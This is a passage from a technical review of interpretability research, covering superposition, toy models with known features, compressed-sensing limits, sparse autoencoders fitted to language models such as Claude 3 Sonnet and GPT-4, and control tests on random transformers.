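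Researchers who emphasized mixed neurons usually concluded that neurons were the wrong units. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* suggested that neurons were "not necessarily the right semantic units" and that combinations of neurons together represent images. *Zoom In* presented the cat-and-car neuron as a problem and also proposed superposition. In 2022, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* cited polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons to prefer directions over neurons.

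Olah and colleagues, however, described a divided field in which many researchers thought that apparently meaningful neurons had been misunderstood. They also complained that readers and journalists often took nuanced papers to support extreme views. Some of the scepticism was about whether networks recognize objects or only textures and imperceptible patterns, but a network that recognizes only textures could still have a separate part for each texture.

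The main experimental papers on deep networks didn't claim that these networks lack separable parts, though someone may have claimed it elsewhere. The clear claims came from the earlier debate about connectionism and concerned networks as small as Network A. The story that researchers concluded networks had no separable parts and were later proved wrong therefore seems to be partly a reconstruction that joins two separate debates. In the research on deep networks, the proposal to use directions instead of neurons as the unit of analysis appeared before anyone had given up on finding parts.

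### What recordings leave undecided

Recording from a polysemantic neuron doesn't reveal why it is polysemantic. Because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by overlapping feature directions and whether a decoder can read the features back, rather than in terms of neurons. A network that was integrated in the strong sense could also produce mixed responses. More precise recordings of the same neuron wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the cases differ in how neurons combine and in how later layers use them.

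It is also hard to establish that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron sometimes responds to French names in text that isn't French. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of research papers, and scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a test that penalizes both misses and false alarms. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Gurnee and colleagues inspected the rest and found that the neuron was responding to section titles. These hardly affected the score because the random text in the test contained so few of them. Other triggers might be so rare that they don't appear in a sample at all.

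Researchers also have to decide whether paper titles and section titles are one property or two, and they can't settle that from recordings. To check whether a method divides a network correctly, they would need to know the network's features independently of the method. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, but researchers can write one for a small network that they build using artificial data.

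## Theory and small models whose features are known

Geometry alone shows that a layer can keep its features perfectly separate even if no neuron responds to only one of them.

### Two features turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with strengths x₁ and x₂. If each feature lies along one neuron's axis, the neurons output x₁ and x₂, and it is obvious which feature each neuron represents. Shi and colleagues consider turning both feature directions by 45 degrees, so that the neurons output (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Both neurons are now polysemantic, and each responds equally strongly to both features.

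Deleting neurons would be just as misleading as recording from them. We can recover x₁ by adding the two outputs and dividing by √2, and x₂ by subtracting the first output from the second and dividing by √2. If the first neuron's output is fixed at zero, both calculations give (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the two features become indistinguishable. An investigator could correctly report that neither neuron has a function of its own, but the intact layer does have separate functions, because x₁ can change by any amount without affecting the readout of x₂. The layer also has no superposition, since it has two neurons for two features.

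The example only works in a layer that can output negative numbers, such as the residual stream of a transformer. A ReLU would replace (x₁ − x₂)/√2 with zero whenever the second feature was stronger, and the layer would lose information.

Elhage and colleagues point out that every neuron in a layer of any size can take part in representing every input, even when there are no more features than dimensions. They think the word "distributed" causes some confusion here. Suppose a layer has to represent sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colours. It could use eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour, or four neurons that are either on or off, which have 2⁴ = 16 joint states. Both codes are distributed, since several neurons represent each item, but every neuron in the eight-neuron code has one clear meaning.

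### Three features in two dimensions

When there are more features than dimensions, the features can no longer be separated perfectly. The simplest symmetrical case has three features pointing 120 degrees apart in a plane, along (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The activation is h = Wf, where W is the matrix with these directions as its columns and f is the list of the three feature strengths. However the neuron axes are turned, each axis can be perpendicular to at most one of the three directions, so every neuron responds to at least two features.

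To read a feature back, we measure how far h extends along that feature's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so each active feature lowers the readouts of the other two by half its own strength. A ReLU then sets negative readouts to zero. The table shows the results when every active feature has strength 1, and the share of inputs that fall into each case if the features are active independently with probability 0.05 or 0.5.

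| Active features | Readouts | After the ReLU | Share of inputs at 0.05 | Share of inputs at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 85.7% | 12.5% |
| One | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 13.5% | 37.5% |
| Two | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.7% | 37.5% |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.01% | 12.5% |

When one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, so no decoder could distinguish them from an empty input. If each feature is active with probability 0.05, at most one is active on about 99.3% of inputs, so we could study the features one at a time with very few errors. At a probability of 0.5, at most one is active on only 50% of inputs.

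The directions and the readout are the same in both cases, and only the inputs differ. How nearly decomposable the system is, in Simon's sense, therefore depends on how sparse its features are and cannot be determined from the weights alone. A larger network might likewise be nearly decomposable on ordinary text but not on text that activates unusually many of its features at once.

The decoder causes the half-strength readouts, because the activation still contains the missing information. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by assigning red, green and blue to the three directions. If a colour uses at most two of them, its point in the plane identifies it uniquely, but a colour that uses all three may share its point with another. For example, a dark red with one third of full red lands on the same point as a salmon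 made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue.

Someone who knows that at least one feature is absent can therefore do better than the ReLU. They can multiply the three readouts by 2/3 and then add the same number to each so that the smallest becomes zero. For two active features, the readouts 1/2, 1/2 and −1 become 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, and then the correct values, 1, 1 and 0.

### What small networks learn

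These arrangements are possible, but training might never produce them. Elhage and colleagues tested this with artificial data. Each input was a list x of n numbers, which they treated as the strengths of n features. Each number was zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, by calculating h = Wx. It then tried to reproduce the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of adjustable constants. Training reduced the squared error, weighting each feature by its importance Iᵢ:

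L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

A linear version, trained without the ReLU, always kept only the m most important features, in perpendicular directions. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active, but stored more as the features became sparser. In one example, with five features and two dimensions, it stored two features when all five were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

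Shi and colleagues work through a simple case that explains why sparsity has this effect. A network has one dimension for two features, each of which is present with probability p and has strength 1 when present. The network could store one feature and always output zero for the other, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could store the features as +1 and −1 and use ReLUs to separate positive from negative values. It is then wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel, and the total expected error is 2p². Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. A linear network can't take full advantage of this, because each active feature also registers as a negative amount of the other.

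The results so far concern directions, because the compressed layer has no privileged basis. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer as well, and trained networks with five neurons on ten features of declining importance. When features were active on at least about half of inputs, each neuron represented one feature. At activation probabilities of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two shared three features. At 0.05 to 0.08, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features. At 0.04 or below, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs, enough for all ten features.

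The number of neurons and features stayed the same throughout, so the change from monosemantic to polysemantic neurons came from the inputs. However, the published solutions are probably tidier than typical ones, because Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. They also acknowledge that the extra ReLU does nothing useful in this task, and that training will find solutions that avoid its effects where possible. They found a similar shift in 40-neuron networks trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which requires the ReLU.

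Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the results for the simpler model. The Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition changed considerably with the choice of nonlinearity, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other networks.

### Overlap as a measure of interaction

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. For a feature with direction Wᵢ, this is

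Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1. In the 120-degree example each feature scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and in a pair of opposite directions each scores 1/2. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered around such fractions, including 3/4 for features at the corners of a tetrahedron and 2/5 for features in a pentagon.

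Features in different shapes were often perpendicular and didn't interfere, so the layer divided into groups whose features interacted with each other but not with those in other groups, rather like Simon's rooms. But Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this structure was "too elegant to be true" of other networks. Shi and colleagues describe a related model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), with a different loss, in which features tend to form one large overlapping block. Some of the neat division therefore comes from the loss the network has to minimize.

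In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) look for such groups without knowing in advance which features belong together. In their example, rock, paper and scissors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. The matrix WᵀW, which gives the overlap between every two features, shows two separate blocks only if the features in each group are listed together.

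The matrix WWᵀ avoids this problem because it sums the features' contributions, so their order doesn't matter. In this example it stretches every vector in the rock-paper-scissors plane by a factor of 3/2 and every vector along the heads-tails axis by a factor of 2. The vectors that a matrix stretches by the same factor form an eigenspace. Features can interfere only if they have components in the same eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, in the toy models, each feature ends up within a single eigenspace once the features use all the available capacity.

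Features can share an eigenspace without interfering. For example, two pairs of opposite features on perpendicular axes share an eigenspace because both pairs have a stretch factor of 2, but neither pair affects the other. Features that overlap directly can interfere, but the actual error also depends on how often they are active and how much of the interference the decoder removes. Interference also differs from the heat flow between Simon's rooms, because one feature changes the value that a later layer reads for another without changing the other feature's strength.

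Ivanov and colleagues also argue that some overlap has a purpose beyond saving space. A network may arrange the days of the week in a circle because their order matters, and treating them as seven independent directions would discard that order. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that features are always independent. But we can't tell from the shape alone whether overlap reflects a relationship between features or only saves space. Elhage and colleagues' networks arranged unrelated features in triangles, a shape that could also represent the relationship between rock, paper and scissors.

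### What compressed sensing guarantees

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. This is normally impossible, because many lists produce the same measurements. It becomes possible if the list is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero, and the measurements keep different sparse lists well apart. A common requirement, the restricted isometry property, is that for every sufficiently sparse list, the sum of the squared measurements is close to the sum of the squared entries. Suitable random measurements have this property with high probability.

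From the lists that fit the measurements, the decoder then picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Candès and colleagues (2006) for lists of n numbers with at most k nonzero entries. Under suitable conditions, a number of measurements proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover every such list exactly. In a network, the list contains the feature strengths, and the measurements are the neurons' outputs. A layer could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, provided that few are active at once.

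However, the next layer of a network multiplies the activation by fixed weights and applies a simple nonlinearity, rather than solving an optimization problem for each input. Garg and colleagues (2026) show that for a single linear readout to be accurate on every sparse input, the width must grow almost as fast as the square of k, the number of active features. Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the width that a linear readout needs, but only roughly doubles the width that sparse optimization needs.

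Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyze the toy model's decoder, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), when features are either present or absent and the decoder only has to identify which are present. If features occur at random and their directions are spread out evenly, a layer of d neurons representing n features in total can handle on the order of d/log n active features at once. If the decoder has to work for every possible combination, the limit falls to the order of √d, even for the best-spread directions they consider.

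The limits differ because interference between features can either accumulate or cancel. When directions are well spread, two features typically overlap by about 1/√d. If k active features all push another feature's readout in the same direction, the total interference is about k/√d, which is small only if k is well below √d. In a random combination, the pushes go in both directions and mostly cancel. A layer can therefore be nearly decomposable on almost every input but not on a few particular combinations of features.

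The choice of decoder also affects what an investigator concludes. For the two features stored as +1 and −1, a linear decoder accounts for at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder accounts for about 95% when p is 0.05. Someone who tried only linear decoders might report that the network represented the features poorly, when the problem was the decoder. A decoder can also be too powerful. If reading a feature requires solving an optimization problem, later layers may be unable to use it, and the investigator would then have isolated a feature that doesn't function as a separate part of the network.

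Elhage and colleagues also use compressed sensing to calculate an upper limit on superposition. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also increases the number active at once. Their calculation implies that the number of features a layer can store grows only in proportion to its width, though a layer of a given width can store more features if they are sparser.

### Why accurate reconstruction doesn't identify the features

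These guarantees assume that the decoder was built using the true feature directions. In a trained network, researchers know only the activations and have to work out both the directions and the strengths of the features. If two features vary freely in two dimensions, any two directions that aren't parallel can reconstruct every activation exactly, so perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the chosen directions are the true ones. Sparsity helps because, when only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie along two lines that match the feature directions.

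But a preference for sparse descriptions can favour the wrong directions. Suppose feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (0, 1), and each has strength 1 when active. Half of the inputs contain A alone, and the other half contain both. The true directions reconstruct every activation perfectly, using an average of 1.5 features per input. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which stand for "A" and "A with B", do the same with only one feature per input. A method that rewards accuracy and sparsity will choose the second pair, in which B has no direction of its own.

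It isn't clear that this choice is wrong. If B never occurs without A, nothing in the activations justifies calling B the real feature and "A with B" a mixture. We know which features are real here only because we specified them before generating the inputs.

Shi and colleagues review several attempts to determine when a fitted dictionary will recover the true directions. Cui and colleagues (2025) found that the best solutions for sparse autoencoders, the small networks commonly trained to fit such dictionaries, matched the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. Tang and colleagues (2026) traced some wrong solutions to the training objective itself, so better optimization wouldn't necessarily fix them. Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that one kind of sparse autoencoder can recover the true directions, but their proof assumes that a particular statistical model generates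 the activations. Applying the result to a language model requires evidence that its activations are close enough to that assumption.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Training can also produce polysemantic neurons when there is no shortage of dimensions, an effect called incidental polysemanticity. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarize, studied it in networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights can push several features toward the same neuron, and training that encourages sparse activity or adds noise can then keep them there.

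A simple calculation suggests why neurons may become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, the probability that a given feature had a neuron to itself would be 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. With 1,000 neurons, it would still be only about 91%. Training is more complicated than random assignment, however.

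Researchers might be able to distinguish collisions from superposition by training the same network several times. Collisions that depend on the starting weights should combine different features each time. But in Elhage and colleagues' models, superposition tended to place features that never occurred together in opposite directions, so some combinations should recur. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and other causes each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

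### Features supplied in advance

The rotated pair alone shows that a layer can have separable features even when no neuron has a function of its own. The trained models show that ordinary training produces superposition in at least some small networks. Elhage and colleagues also note that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, as their models would predict if later layers detect rarer features. This trend is encouraging, but other differences between early and late layers could also produce it.

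It is much harder to argue from these models that large networks have separable features. Toy models receive a list of features as input and learn to reproduce each one, whereas language models learn to predict text and receive no such list. Since the designers of a toy model put the features there, finding them can't show that features also exist in networks where nobody put them.

Whether a toy model keeps its designer's chosen features separate depends on the inputs and the loss. When Elhage and colleagues made two features always occur together and gave the network too few dimensions for both, it stored their sum along one direction and discarded their difference. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found that a network with one dimension could also merge two unrelated features if both were important and often active. When features are equally important and always active, the loss doesn't favour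 the chosen features over mixtures of them, so the network uses arbitrary directions.

None of the models is integrated in the strong sense, so they also can't show what the neurons of a network that is would look like, or whether anyone could tell them apart from neurons in superposition.

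## Sparse dictionaries fitted to trained language models

In a trained language model, researchers have to estimate the feature directions from the activations, and they have mainly tried to do this with sparse dictionary learning. Olshausen and Field applied the idea to the visual cortex in the 1990s. Since 2023, the usual tool for language models has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

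An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values f, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each latent has a row of weights in Wₑ and an offset in bₑ, which together determine how active it is for a given input. Its column in W_d is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The ReLU sets a latent to zero whenever its weighted sum plus offset is negative, so most latents can be inactive on any one input.

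Training adjusts these weights and offsets over millions or billions of activations to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which sums the latent values, so every active latent raises the loss. Researchers also fix the length of each decoder direction or include that length in the penalty. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions, without making the latents any sparser.

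The analyst chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity, and the number of latents, known as the dictionary's width. A layer of 512 neurons can have a dictionary of 512 latents or 100,000, and no property of the layer determines which. The loss has no term for what the latents mean or how the network uses the activation afterwards. People or language models label the latents later by looking at the texts that activate them.

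Suppose four neurons output (3.1, 2.9, 1.1, 0.9), and an SAE with eight latents has learned the directions below. The encoder measures how far the activation extends along each direction, subtracts 0.2, and sets negative results to zero.

| Latent | Direction | Extent | Latent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 0.2 | 0 |
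| 4 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0 | 0 |
| 5–8 | Opposites of 1–4 | −4.0, −2.0, −0.2, 0 | 0 |

All four neurons are active, but only two of the eight latents are. Adding 3.8 times the first direction to 1.8 times the second gives a reconstruction of (2.8, 2.8, 1.0, 1.0), with a squared error of 0.12.

If λ is 0.4, the loss is 0.12 + 0.4 × 5.6 = 2.36. The SAE could reconstruct the activation perfectly by subtracting nothing and also using latent 3, but the loss would then be 0.4 × 6.2 = 2.48. A dictionary made of the four neuron axes would give a loss of at least 3.04. The loss therefore favours a slightly inaccurate description with two active latents over an exact one with three or one in terms of neurons. As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the latents that matter, here from 4.0 to 3.8 and from 2.0 to 1.8.

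### Readable directions in small models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues fitted SAEs mainly to the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored latents with an automated method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 read texts that activated a latent and wrote a description of it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

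In the early layers, the SAE's latents scored far higher than the neuron basis, random directions, principal components and independent components. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent components, and in the final layer they scored barely higher than the alternatives. Many scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

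Cunningham and colleagues found the coordinates of the residual stream no more interpretable than random directions, so a dictionary that does better than the neuron basis proves little here. Outperforming independent components is harder and therefore more informative. The researchers also found that dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. So the gain in interpretability isn't evidence that the model represents more features than it has dimensions, since features that were merely rotated away from the axes could also produce it.

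In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues compared latents with neurons in an MLP layer, where there was some reason to expect neurons to have clear meanings. Their transformer had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096. They excluded 168 latents that were never active in a large sample and 292 that were active extremely rarely, which left 3,636.

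"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) because more powerful methods of dictionary learning might recover features that the model itself can't use. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons without being told which were which. Polysemantic neurons often look monosemantic to someone who sees only their strongest responses, so the team divided each latent's or neuron's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the range. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The rubric covered how confident he was in an explanation, how well the examples and the effects on the output fitted it, and how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median interval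 of a latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

This is direct evidence that the latents were easier to understand than the neurons, though it comes from one judge, who had helped develop the method. The latents also did better in automated tests. In 74% of cases, a language model given a description of a latent could tell which output tokens the latent made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

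Bricken and colleagues also examined a few latents in detail, choosing ones that were easy to analyze. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98% of those that activated it above 5. No neuron in the layer responded to Arabic script in this way. Across the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, the team found only one piece of Arabic text in total. When they held the latent at its maximum value, the model's output shifted towards Arabic script. The SAE was not trained on the model's outputs, so this effect is better evidence about the network than the text that activated the latent.

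### Millions of latents in large models

A one-layer transformer is much simpler than any model people use, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

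Some latents were abstract. One responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. A latent that tracked only word patterns shouldn't do this. But Templeton and colleagues chose such examples because they were easy to interpret, and didn't present them as typical.

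In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the 34 million latents were dead, meaning they stayed inactive across 10 million tokens. That left roughly 12 million live latents. In the smallest dictionary, 2% were dead.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues largely solved this problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Only 7% of the latents were dead in their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. They started the encoder and decoder with matching weights, and added a training term that used dead latents to account for the remaining error. They also replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. In the worked example, TopK with k = 2 would keep the values 4.0 and 2.0 without shrinking them.

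Gao and colleagues also judged accuracy more strictly. Researchers often reported how much of a model's performance a reconstruction preserved, compared with deleting the activation altogether. The GPT-4 dictionary preserved 98.2% by this measure, but deleting the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. When they substituted the same dictionary's reconstruction for the activation, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much compute.

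High readability scores can mislead in a similar way. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" received a high score even though it covered many cases where the latent didn't respond, along with nearly all the cases where it did. They warn that this error gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

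### How strong a claim each study supports

Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claim about a feature, from its presence in an activation to its role in explaining the network's computation. The table lists these kinds of claim alongside the evidence from the four SAE studies.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation carries some information about the feature | Strong for many latents in all four studies |
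| 2. Accessibility | A specified kind of decoder can read the feature accurately | Varies by feature; Gao and colleagues tested 61 properties |
| 3. Identification | The method has recovered the feature's own direction | Indirect; Bricken and colleagues found matching latents in a second model |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same with the reconstruction in place of the activation | Partial in Cunningham and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues |
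| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Good for selected latents in Bricken and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues also changed outputs |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account in terms of features predicts new effects inside the network and in its behaviour | Little beyond single latents |

These claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. Someone can read a feature's value accurately without knowing its direction, and can substitute a reconstruction that preserves the network's behaviour without reproducing its computation.

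Even a clear latent can fall short on accessibility. The Arabic latent had a correlation of 0.74 with a measure of Arabic script, so it accounts for only about 55% of the variation in that measure (0.74² ≈ 0.55). It was often inactive on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another latent was active in exactly those places. A decoder that used both latents would predict the measure better, but the feature "Arabic script" would then no longer correspond to one latent.

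Identification is the weakest point, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely without finding the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three out of four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the known features in artificial data while accounting for about 71% of the variance. A figure like Templeton and colleagues' 65% is therefore very weak evidence of how many true features a dictionary contains. Bricken and colleagues have somewhat better evidence. They trained a second transformer from different random starting weights, and its dictionary contained an Arabic latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. The latent is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but two models trained on the same text might share a useful mixture of features as easily as a single feature. Bricken and colleagues took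 no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

The substitution tests show that every dictionary left something out. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. In the one-layer transformer, the main dictionary preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. A larger dictionary preserved 94.5%, but it had 131,072 latents for 512 neurons.

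The evidence that networks use these directions is better, at least for the latents that researchers tested. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent for apostrophes, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as one would expect from words like "let's". They also edited activations to make a model name a different person as the recipient of a gift, which required changing fewer SAE latents than principal components. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, whose latents affect the output almost directly, so there is little doubt about the pathway. In a model with many layers, a latent can change behaviour through routes that nobody has traced.

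All four studies recovered a sparser and more readable description of activations. For some latents, they also showed that the description identifies directions the network responds to in a sensible way. These results fall short of a mechanism, because an SAE of this kind is trained on the activations at one place in the network and does not describe how earlier weights produce each latent's value or how later layers combine the latents into an output. Researchers have to work that out through further experiments, or by fitting other tools such as transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation instead of its activations.

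A description can be both sparse and accurate without capturing any structure. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a separate entry for each activation. The readability tests are needed to rule out such cases, and they depend on human judgment or on language models that imitate it.

### Practical tasks and the loss of priority

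By 2025 many researchers wanted to know whether the dictionaries could do anything that simpler tools couldn't. In one encouraging case, a group had used SAE latents to remove a bias from a classifier. In another, a different group had used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text searches. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) observed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that each of these studies examined a single example in detail, and that some compared SAEs with stronger alternatives than others did.

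Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison of probes trained on SAE latents and probes trained on the original activations. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but worse on average, and adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. Their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline.

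In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. In the announcement, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described a test of whether probes could detect harmful user requests to the model Gemma 2. Some requests included jailbreaks, additions meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers kept some jailbreaks and datasets out of training to see how well the probes would generalize. They had expected SAEs to do well here, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

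An ordinary linear probe on the activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on unfamiliar data, where 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and handled new requests of the same kind, but they did noticeably worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks and datasets. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap between the single-latent probes and the linear probe. A linear probe also did worse when trained on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

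The SAE helped the team check the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before running the comparison, so the SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's success. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in datasets without using SAEs.

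Smith and colleagues offered several possible explanations for their result. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the dictionary could be correct and the linear probe could be combining many features. Or the model may have a suitable feature that the dictionary missed. On Shi and colleagues' scale, the probe shows that harmful intent is accessible, but not that the model uses the probe's direction. Someone who inspected only the dictionary could easily have reported that this information had no direction of its own, even though a simple probe could find a usable one in the same activations. A dictionary's failure to isolate something is therefore open to the same doubts as the failure of single neurons to do so.

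The team called its probing results disheartening but said those results alone wouldn't have made it change course. Other groups' negative results on probing, making models forget information and steering their behaviour also influenced the decision. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexpected behaviour and didn't advise everyone to abandon them.

Other researchers have continued to build sparse dictionaries. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released dictionaries for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and used selected latents to make the models refuse requests. This is evidence that those latents can influence behaviour, but it doesn't show what normally makes the models refuse.

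In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This fits the DeepMind test, where the researchers already knew they were looking for harmful intent and had thousands of labelled examples. It also explains why SAEs can still be relevant to decomposition even though linear probes outperformed them, since a probe can't supply a list of candidate parts.

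## Control experiments with random networks and random dictionaries

A list of readable latents is good evidence that a network has separable parts only if the same method would have produced a worse list for a network without them. Neuroscientists saw why this matters in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists many methods of interpreting neural networks, including SAEs, that can similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

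Some researchers have tested SAEs by randomizing the network and training the SAE on it as usual. Others have kept the trained network and prevented the SAE from learning its own directions.

### SAEs fitted to random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted TopK SAEs to the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it:

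- the model as it was before any training;
- a model whose weights they had all replaced with random numbers, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix;
- a model randomized in the same way, except that it kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the network.

They also ran a control designed to fail, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so its input carried no consistent information about the text.

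Scores for 100 latents per SAE measured how well a language model could judge, from an automatically written description, whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction accuracy was also much more similar between trained and random networks than between either and the noise control.

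A simple measure of how specific each latent was did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in random models it stayed lower and didn't rise. Only trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

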